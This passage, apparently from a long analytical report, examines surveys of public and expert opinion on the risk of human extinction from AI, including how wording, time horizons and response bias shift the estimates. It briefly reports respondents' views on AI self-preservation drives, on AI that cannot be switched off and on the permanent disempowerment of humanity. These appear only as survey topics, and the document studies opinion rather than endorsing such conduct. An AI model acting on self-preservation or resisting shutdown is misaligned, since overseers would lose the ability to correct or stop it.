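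Scales whose lowest option is 1% rule out smaller answers. Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia in 2013. They labelled their lowest option, 1 in 100, "No chance, almost no chance" and labelled 2 in 10 a "Slight possibility". Of the respondents, 24% put the chance of human extinction within 100 years at 50% or higher.

A July 2018 survey asked 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk to type a percentage instead of choosing from a list of options. For the next 100 years, 13% gave a chance of 50% or higher, about half the share in the earlier survey. Respondents could type any small number, but only 4% typed something between 0 and 1, while 20% typed 0 and 12% typed 1. Most people therefore seem to have thought in whole percentages without being told to. Some of the zeros probably came from people who would have accepted 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million if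 they had thought of it.

Half of the 2018 questions asked whether humans would "go extinct" and the other half asked whether they would "be wiped out", but this difference in wording did not significantly affect the answers.

The respondents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). For the 100-year question, the median rating was 65 and the most common was 100. These ratings could reflect real beliefs about extinction, but some respondents may have been confident in numbers they had just made up, since 49 of them volunteered in a comment box that they rarely or never thought about the subject.

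### Fifty, one hundred and five hundred years

The same 395 people estimated the chance of extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, and their medians were 1%, 5% and 20%. One way to judge these answers is to ask what a constant danger would imply. If the risk in any one year is h, the chance of extinction within t years is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − h)^t

If the annual risk is constant, a 1% chance over 50 years implies a risk of about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, each year. The same annual risk gives about 2% over a century (1 − 0.99²) and about 9.6% over five centuries (1 − 0.99^10). The actual medians were more than twice as high.

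| Horizon | Median answer | Constant risk fitted to the 50-year answer | Constant risk fitted to the 500-year answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 1% | 2.2% |
| 100 years | 5% | 2% | 4.4% |
| 500 years | 20% | 9.6% | 20% |

Taken literally, the medians imply a risk that changes over time: 1% in the first 50 years, 4% in the next 50 if humanity survives the first 50, and then about 2% in each later half-century. Someone who expects the most dangerous technologies to arrive in two or three generations could consistently hold that view.

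Rounding is a simpler explanation. As the last column shows, a constant risk that matches the 500-year answer comes fairly close to the other two. The 50-year answer fits least well, but it is also the least precise, because 34% of people typed 0 and another 19% typed 1. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that people ignore the time horizon. However, the design made it easier to be consistent, because everyone answered all three questions and could see that only the number of years differed. People who saw only one of the questions might have given more similar answers for 50 and 500 years.

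### When extinction is "likely"

Most pollsters ask people whether an AI disaster is likely, rather than asking for a probability. People attach very different numbers to words like "likely". Karger recalls a *New York Times* podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI. When the interviewer pressed her for a number, she said about 15%.

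Two polls from April 2023 show how much the time horizon in a question affects the answers. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 Americans on Prolific and weighted the answers to represent all US adults. It estimated that 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The polling company YouGov had just asked a similar question with no time limit, and 44% had answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities points out that YouGov's respondents could have had the distant future in mind.

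The answer options also differed. Rethink Priorities let people say that extinction was "slightly likely", and did not count them among those who thought it at least moderately likely. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could comfortably choose that answer. On a scale of "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" and "not likely at all", the same person has to choose between "somewhat likely", which counts as expecting extinction, and "not very likely", which counts as dismissing it.

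The Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey used such a scale in late October, when it asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". One was "AI will destroy humanity", which 20% called very likely and 34% somewhat likely, for a combined 53% because of rounding. The question had no "not sure" option, but the previous one, about whether AI would be good or bad for humanity, did, and 13% chose it.

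The other answers in that survey make it hard to believe that 53% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. Only 47% said that AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% must have called the destruction of humanity likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. Majorities also called all five predictions likely, including ones that conflict. Some 61% said it was likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% said it was likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. Since everyone answered both questions, at least 24% must have called both likely.

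Part of the explanation may be acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given. People also probably use "somewhat likely" for anything that could well happen. A person can easily think that either of two mutually exclusive predictions might come true, even though they cannot both have a probability above 50%.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a much lower figure. In the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The polls' different samples and wording are a more plausible explanation for the gap than a halving of belief in an AI apocalypse in seven months. For example, respondents could take "destroy humanity" to include the ruin of civilisation without extinction.

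### Likelihood and concern

Other polls measure how concerned people are rather than how likely they think a catastrophe is. In early April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities criticised this wording because respondents could be reporting how probable they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 could truthfully answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so bad.

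When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, 72% said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. A large share of people may therefore express concern about human extinction when a pollster raises it but rarely think about AI.

The strength of the claim in the question also affects the answers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Almost anyone who takes the subject seriously can be concerned about a potential threat. The threat also need not come from AI acting on its own. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents.

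The table puts these results side by side. Every row comes from a survey of American adults or voters.

| Date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| April 2023 | AI causes extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| April 2023 | AI causes extinction, no date | 44% very or somewhat likely |
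| October 2025 | AI destroys humanity, no date | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| April 2023 | AI causes the end of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| September 2026 | Future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Wording can matter just as much for milder questions. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" may have made people imagine hostile machines. Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so.

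Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that people were hiding their real views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. It asked respondents to guess how many Americans would call human extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, since people may be more candid about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while only 9% of respondents called it that likely themselves. The gap could mean that some respondents understated their own fears, or that they overestimated other people's.

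### Asking people to name the danger

A question that mentions extinction caused by AI makes people think of it. To avoid this, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, asked Americans and Dutch people to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. According to Rethink Priorities (2024), about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI.

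Rethink Priorities explains that open questions elicit the threats people think of unprompted, and keep them from choosing a risk they had never heard of. The answers are therefore a good measure of how prominent a danger is in people's minds, but not of how probable they think it is. A person with room for three answers might write nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, and still consider AI a serious threat. Someone else might write AI because of a recent film, yet think extinction of any kind almost impossible.

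A list of possible causes reminds respondents of risks, but the results depend on how many they can choose. In its 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, the lowest share of the five specific causes listed. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allowed up to three choices, and 55% chose nuclear war and 26% a pandemic. The share for a pandemic was more than three times that in the earlier survey, while the share for nuclear war was less than a third higher. This would be expected if a pandemic is many people's second or third choice. AI's share could also rise if respondents were allowed more choices, even if no one had become more worried about it.

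Ratings and rankings can also both be accurate and still seem to contradict each other, because a danger can worry half the population even if almost nobody ranks it first. In a 2023 YouGov survey, nearly half of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

### Before and after September 2026

In September 2026, warnings about AI from people inside the industry made headlines, and several polls followed. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same week, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits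 new high* (2026) days later.

These majorities and the 27% in The Argument's poll from early June came from different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that the warnings doubled the number of believers. The Politico poll was about what AI could do, The Argument's was about what was likely, and CBS News asked about harm to people, which falls far short of extinction. The Yahoo/YouGov survey had also already found a majority, 53%, in October 2025, eleven months before the September news. Comparing that survey with the Politico poll would show little change.

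Comparisons between polls by the same company are safer when the wording stays the same. YouGov again asked Americans about AI causing the end of the human race between November 27 and December 3, 2024, and MarketingProfs reports that 36% were very or somewhat concerned. That was ten points lower than in April 2023, a bigger drop than chance is likely to produce in samples of this size. YouGov found 41% concerned in March 2026, but it had changed the question to ask about "a technology" ending the human race, so the comparable results end before the September news.

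Quinnipiac University asked one question both before and after the warnings. In late September 2026, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which the university describes as little changed from March. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from September 18 to 21, indicates that concern was growing. Both could be right, since a warning about extinction may change how serious people think AI's risks are without changing what they expect from it in daily life.

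Some of the anxiety also predates the warnings. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. If fears were already rising, an increase between spring and autumn 2026 would not show that the September news caused it. A better test would have asked the same people the same extinction question in late August and late September. This would have removed differences in wording, sample and polling company, though it could not have separated the effect of the warnings from that of other events that month.

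### Likely, but not important

Voters in The Argument's poll also named the two issues that mattered most to them, and only 6% included AI. Twenty-five percent of all voters said extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

If 27% of voters think extinction likely and 25% think so without listing AI as a top issue, then only about 2% both think extinction likely and list AI. About 7% of those who think extinction likely therefore list AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding in the published figures makes both shares uncertain, but thinking that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter lists AI as a top issue.

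The 2018 survey on Mechanical Turk had a similar result. Respondents rated how much priority the government should give to preventing human extinction, and their ratings were only weakly related to how likely they thought extinction was. The correlation was 0.18 or 0.19 for each of the three time horizons, so differences in the estimates accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the ratings.

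Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He expects opinion to change quickly once they do, and compares this to the reaction when the US Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion. Rethink Priorities found some support for this in 2023. People's worry about AI depended more on whether they expected it to do net harm than on whether they expected extinction. Losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and people may feel that they can do something about job loss.

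Another possible explanation is that many of these voters do not believe extinction will probably happen. A pollster could check by asking everyone who answers "likely" for a percentage and a date. If most of them said something like 5% within the next few centuries, their greater concern about prices or health care would be unsurprising. If they said 60% within 30 years, Jain's explanation would look much stronger.

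## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

Question wording might affect AI researchers less than it affects people who answer public polls about extinction, most of whom have rarely thought about the subject. Researchers know the technology and usually have quantitative training. The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the source of the widely quoted figure of 5%, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It measures the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups of respondents different versions of a question.

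For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research. It offered each participant $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Of 20,066 email addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) was smaller, with 738 respondents from two conferences and a response rate of 17%. On its opening page, AI Impacts acknowledged that many of the questions were very uncertain and asked for "current best guesses".

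To keep the survey short, AI Impacts sent most questions to only 5–50% of respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, according to AI Impacts, so some critics were wrong to conclude from the small samples that people had refused to answer.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

In 2023 each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. Each question asked "What probability do you put on" something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

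| Cause named | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median in the middle row, for extinction caused by losing control of AI, was 10%, twice the 5% median for extinction from AI in general. This is odd because losing control is only one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

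In 2022, AI Impacts offered two explanations for the difference between the answers to the two questions. It could be noise, since different people answered each question, or it could come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches one's mental picture of it. If researchers picture an AI disaster as a loss of control, the question that mentions control will seem to describe a more likely event. Grace (2022) added in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the median lay close to the divide between people who answered 5% and those who answered 10%.

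The 2023 figures support Grace's point. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about control. That four-point difference doubled the median because so many people choose round numbers. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Chance is a less convincing explanation now that two waves have shown the same pattern, but mentioning control probably has a much smaller effect than the doubled median suggests.

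The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell by six percentage points with the time limit, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the median stayed at 5%. Respondents may have expected most of the danger to come within a century anyway, or paid little attention to the time limit.

In all three versions, researchers were asked for a percentage and given no examples of rare events. Their answers were fairly stable across the three wordings, but the results don't show whether they would give much lower numbers if asked for "1 in X", as the college graduates did.

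### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

Before the extinction question, every respondent answered a broader one about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. In the 2023 survey, 2,704 people answered this question.

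| Effect on humanity | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

Individual respondents often took both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

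The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as the median for two of the three extinction questions. This is some evidence about partition dependence, the pull toward an equal split among the answers offered. If that pull were strong enough to turn a private belief of 0.1% into an answer of about 5% on a yes-or-no extinction question, it would raise the same belief to only about 2% on a question with five categories. So the researchers' 5% is unlikely to be just a tiny belief inflated by a yes-or-no question.

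The same people answered both questions, which weakens this test. Someone who had written 5% next to "human extinction" a few minutes earlier could have repeated it. The questions also differ in what they ask about, since only the five-category question assumes that HLMI will exist, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. Those differences might hide a real effect. Giving each respondent only one of the two questions, chosen at random, would be a cleaner test.

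The means agree much less closely: 9% for "extremely bad" and between 14.4% and 19.4% for the extinction questions. Partition dependence would produce a gap in this direction. So would respondents entering 50 when they have no idea, since that is harder to do when five numbers must add up to 100. The typical researcher seems to have given much the same answer in both formats, while a minority gave far higher numbers when asked about extinction alone.

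### Wording and timelines

Wording had much larger effects on when researchers expected machines to outperform people.

AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to both questions. In 2023, respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace reported that the gap was also 17 years in the 2022 survey, with the first group at 29 years and the second at 46.

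An even larger difference came from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task (HLMI), and others forecast when machines could do every occupation ("full automation of labor"). Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, or soon after it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The gap was more than 60 years in every wave from 2016 to 2023.

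The 69-year gap may not be purely an effect of wording. People in the occupations group first made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. That exercise could have made them think of obstacles. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, although that can hardly explain so large a gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the gap as a framing effect, but misdescribes HLMI as able to do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. That is a much weaker standard than the one the researchers read, and it would make a long gap unsurprising.

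The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. AI Impacts fits a curve to the three points each person gives and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

Timelines matter for estimates of risk because AI that doesn't exist yet can't cause a disaster. Someone might think that AI able to outperform people at everything would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived. Without changing that view, they would get different estimates of the risk by 2047 depending on which forecast they used. Using the forecast for tasks, the chance of a catastrophe by then is 50% × 10%, or about 5%. The forecast for occupations reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116, so the chance would be between 1% and 5%.

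In the first experiment, people who were given a date and asked for a probability gave later forecasts for HLMI than people who were given a probability and asked for a date. The same effect may apply to the extinction figures, because AI Impacts has always asked about extinction in the first way. If it instead asked in how many years the chance of extinction would reach 5%, the median answer might well be much less than 100 years.

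Researchers do not seem to derive their estimates of risk from their timelines in any simple way. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for full automation 48 years earlier. That would leave less time to make the technology safe, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

### Criticisms and replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer", and he objected that respondents had to assume in some of them that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be built. He said almost any answers to those questions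 could support alarming conclusions.

The assumption about HLMI can't explain the 5%, because the extinction questions did not include it and the medians for those questions were at least as high. It is harder to rule out that merely asking about extinction makes it seem more likely. AI Impacts notes that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Comparing the two halves would show whether this made a difference. Grace replied more broadly that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that they should be asked in at least one survey.

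Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. The missing detail does limit what the answers can tell us, but it doesn't show that they are too high. In psychology experiments, spelling out the ways an event could happen usually raises the probability people give it, so a more specific question might have produced higher estimates.

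AI Impacts concedes one of the most important problems, that the questions combine extinction with disempowerment. It combined them because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity. As a result, the answers don't show how much of the 5% is for extinction. AI Impacts suspects it may be a small part, since some respondents wrote comments about other disasters. Headlines saying that researchers gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity were therefore wrong, or at least went beyond the data.

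The critics also worried about who had answered. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that busy senior people often did the same. She also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. AI Impacts found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general, but their views were similar. Extremely bad outcomes got at least a 5% chance from 59% of respondents with over 1,000 citations and 57.8% of all respondents. Career length made more difference, as the share was 48% among people with 20 or more years in their field, so their median must have been below 5%.

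A more serious worry is that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this had much effect. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them only a little or very little, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

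These checks make it unlikely that committed activists produced the result, but a milder bias is harder to exclude. If people who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only half of the researchers AI Impacts tried to reach, and the true median would be on the verge of falling below 5%. Differences of that size do occur in this survey; people working in industry, for example, were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Response bias is less likely to overturn the finding that a sizeable minority is worried. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and the true share would be half that only if those people were about 2.6 times as likely to respond as everyone else.

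AI Impacts also counted 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering anything. Most of them probably left for ordinary reasons, but some may have objected to the questions, as Dietterich did. In the worst case, all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and including them would have lowered the share who gave at least 5% from 57.8% to about 49%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a much more extreme example of selection. It put nearly the same extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard University, and the median answer before the event was 40–60%. The main reason for the difference is probably that people who attend an event about existential risk tend to be worried about it, though the question also had an added qualification and offered ranges instead of a blank, and AI had advanced a good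 deal since 2023.

Some critics were suspicious because AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's influence on the field's agenda. AI Impacts replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Grace also pointed to an essay in which she argued against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. None of this shows that the choice of topic was neutral, but critics can check the analysis because the question wordings and anonymised answers are public.

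Dietterich's last objection was that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts largely agrees, and calls the forecasts rough and unreliable. But it argues that governments have to act on somebody's guesses, and that the survey disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

It disagrees with a related suggestion, that researchers who say 5% really mean something like 0.01%. A person with such a tiny number in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many people also answered well above 10%, and it would be strange if those were all clumsy attempts to express a minuscule risk. AI Impacts adds that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas one would expect them to have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates. This last argument is weaker, because people who already find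 the danger plausible are likely to spend more time thinking about it. Knowing the arguments for AI risk may matter too, as Field (2025) investigated in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

### Worries in researchers' own words

According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The question was open and didn't suggest any risks. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* reports that the most common answer in the preprint, by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse in general (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%), while existential risk got 3%.

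Both titles claim too much. Respondents could name only one worry, so the other 97% may also have been concerned about extinction but named something that worried them more. For example, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and considers harm from misinformation almost certain could easily name misinformation. The answers also varied widely, with only about one researcher in nine naming the most common worry.

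The ESPAI results support the same conclusion when researchers rate their concern instead of giving probabilities. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh. So the same population of researchers can give extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5% and still be more concerned about false information such as deepfakes.

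The UCL question, like the open question put to the public, can't show whether the 5% is too high, and the team says the answers are valuable for reasons other than prediction. Asking the same people for their main worry and then for a probability of extinction would show how many of those who never mention extinction still consider it a serious possibility.

The UCL sample was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI's, but AI Impacts criticises its methods. The response rate was 4%, the team does not appear to have reported any attempt to measure the resulting bias, and it seems to have excluded about 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a competing survey, but the low response rate does leave more room for selection bias. It is unclear whether that bias would raise or lower the 3% estimate.

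### Earlier surveys and newer ones

Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, before the ESPAI, that asked experts to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes. The average probability of an "extremely good" outcome ranged from 17% to 31% across four groups of experts, an early sign of how much these estimates depend on which experts are asked.

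The median probability that ESPAI respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported a median of 2% for a similar question, which they had put to 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019. They had changed the wording of many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so it is hard to tell whether the difference came from the respondents or the wording.

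Other surveys did not ask for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, of whom 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and 30% to another. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about how AI would turn out and 17% were pessimistic. This is consistent with the ESPAI, in which most respondents expected good outcomes but still gave disaster a few percent chance.

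Each of these surveys records opinion at one point in a field that has changed quickly, and more recent figures are scarce. AI Impacts ran its fourth wave in 2024. In July 2025, an Effective Altruism Forum user asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. The April 2026 review of AGI forecasting still relied on the 2023 wave.

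In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part in its survey a link where they could say why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. So some sceptics do stay away on purpose, but 12 answers are far too few to estimate how many.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. These results don't by themselves show a sharp rise in concern, because the 2023 options did not include stopping. Preferring slower progress is also different from estimating a risk.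 A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might favour a slowdown because so much is at stake, while another who puts it at 10% might oppose one because they doubt that it would help.

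## Occupation, familiarity with safety arguments, and who gets asked

People who work on preventing AI disasters give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. The 59 safety leaders gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, while the researchers' median in the ESPAI was 5% for a similar outcome. No leader answered below 5%, so at least half of the researchers gave an estimate no higher than the lowest leader's.

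The leaders' answers also varied widely. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the highest was 95%. Some of the spread came from how they understood the word "disempowerment". One leader put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans were gone.

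Philosophers of AI and people in similarly speculative fields were already giving higher estimates than technical researchers at least a decade ago. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, they put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 20%, compared with about 7% for technical researchers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

### Differences among people who work on AI risk

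Estimates can differ as much between two safety organisations as between safety researchers and everyone else. In May 2021 a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both questions asked for the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, the first because of too little technical safety research and the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted.

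| Employer named | Respondents | Mean, too little safety research | Mean, AI not doing what people wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Another organisation | 22 | 19% | 28% |
| None | 17 | about 33% (calculated from the other rows) | 45% |
| All respondents | 44 | 30% | 40% |

Without the five people from MIRI, the overall mean for the first question would fall from 30% to about 25%. A survey of this size can therefore give a noticeably different result depending on how many people from one office reply.

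*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a similar survey from August 2020, gave lower numbers. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers and got 75 responses. One of the organisers later reported a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. The question covered deliberate misuse as well as accidents, which should have made the answers higher than in 2021.

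MIRI's share of the respondents may explain part of the difference. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020 worked there, compared with five of 27 in 2021. The answer format may also have pulled the 2020 answers down, because people chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. In 2021, respondents could give any number.

### Two views of what AI is

Field looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements by emailing 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Of these, 111 responded. Academics made up 66% of the sample, people in industry 16% and safety researchers 9%. These percentages match 57, 14 and 8 people out of 86, so the results for safety researchers probably come from about eight people. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

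Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field did not ask for probabilities, although the paper has "P(doom)" in its title. The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
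| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups nearly agree that advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they disagree much more about whether people could still switch it off.

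Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, "AI as controllable tool", people who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected self-preservation drives to emerge and thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters come from correlations between statements, and many respondents may hold some opinions from each. On average, for example, respondents were almost exactly neutral on whether future AIs will be tools without goals.

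The survey also asked how well people knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain other things, such as its own survival, that would help it reach that goal. 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well. Field writes in the abstract that 21% had "heard of" it, which is too low, because about another 16% knew a little about it. The remaining 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

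People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The contrast was starker for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than humans. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

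### Learning the arguments

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. If so, among people with the same job, those who know the research better should be more worried, and people should become more worried as they learn about it.

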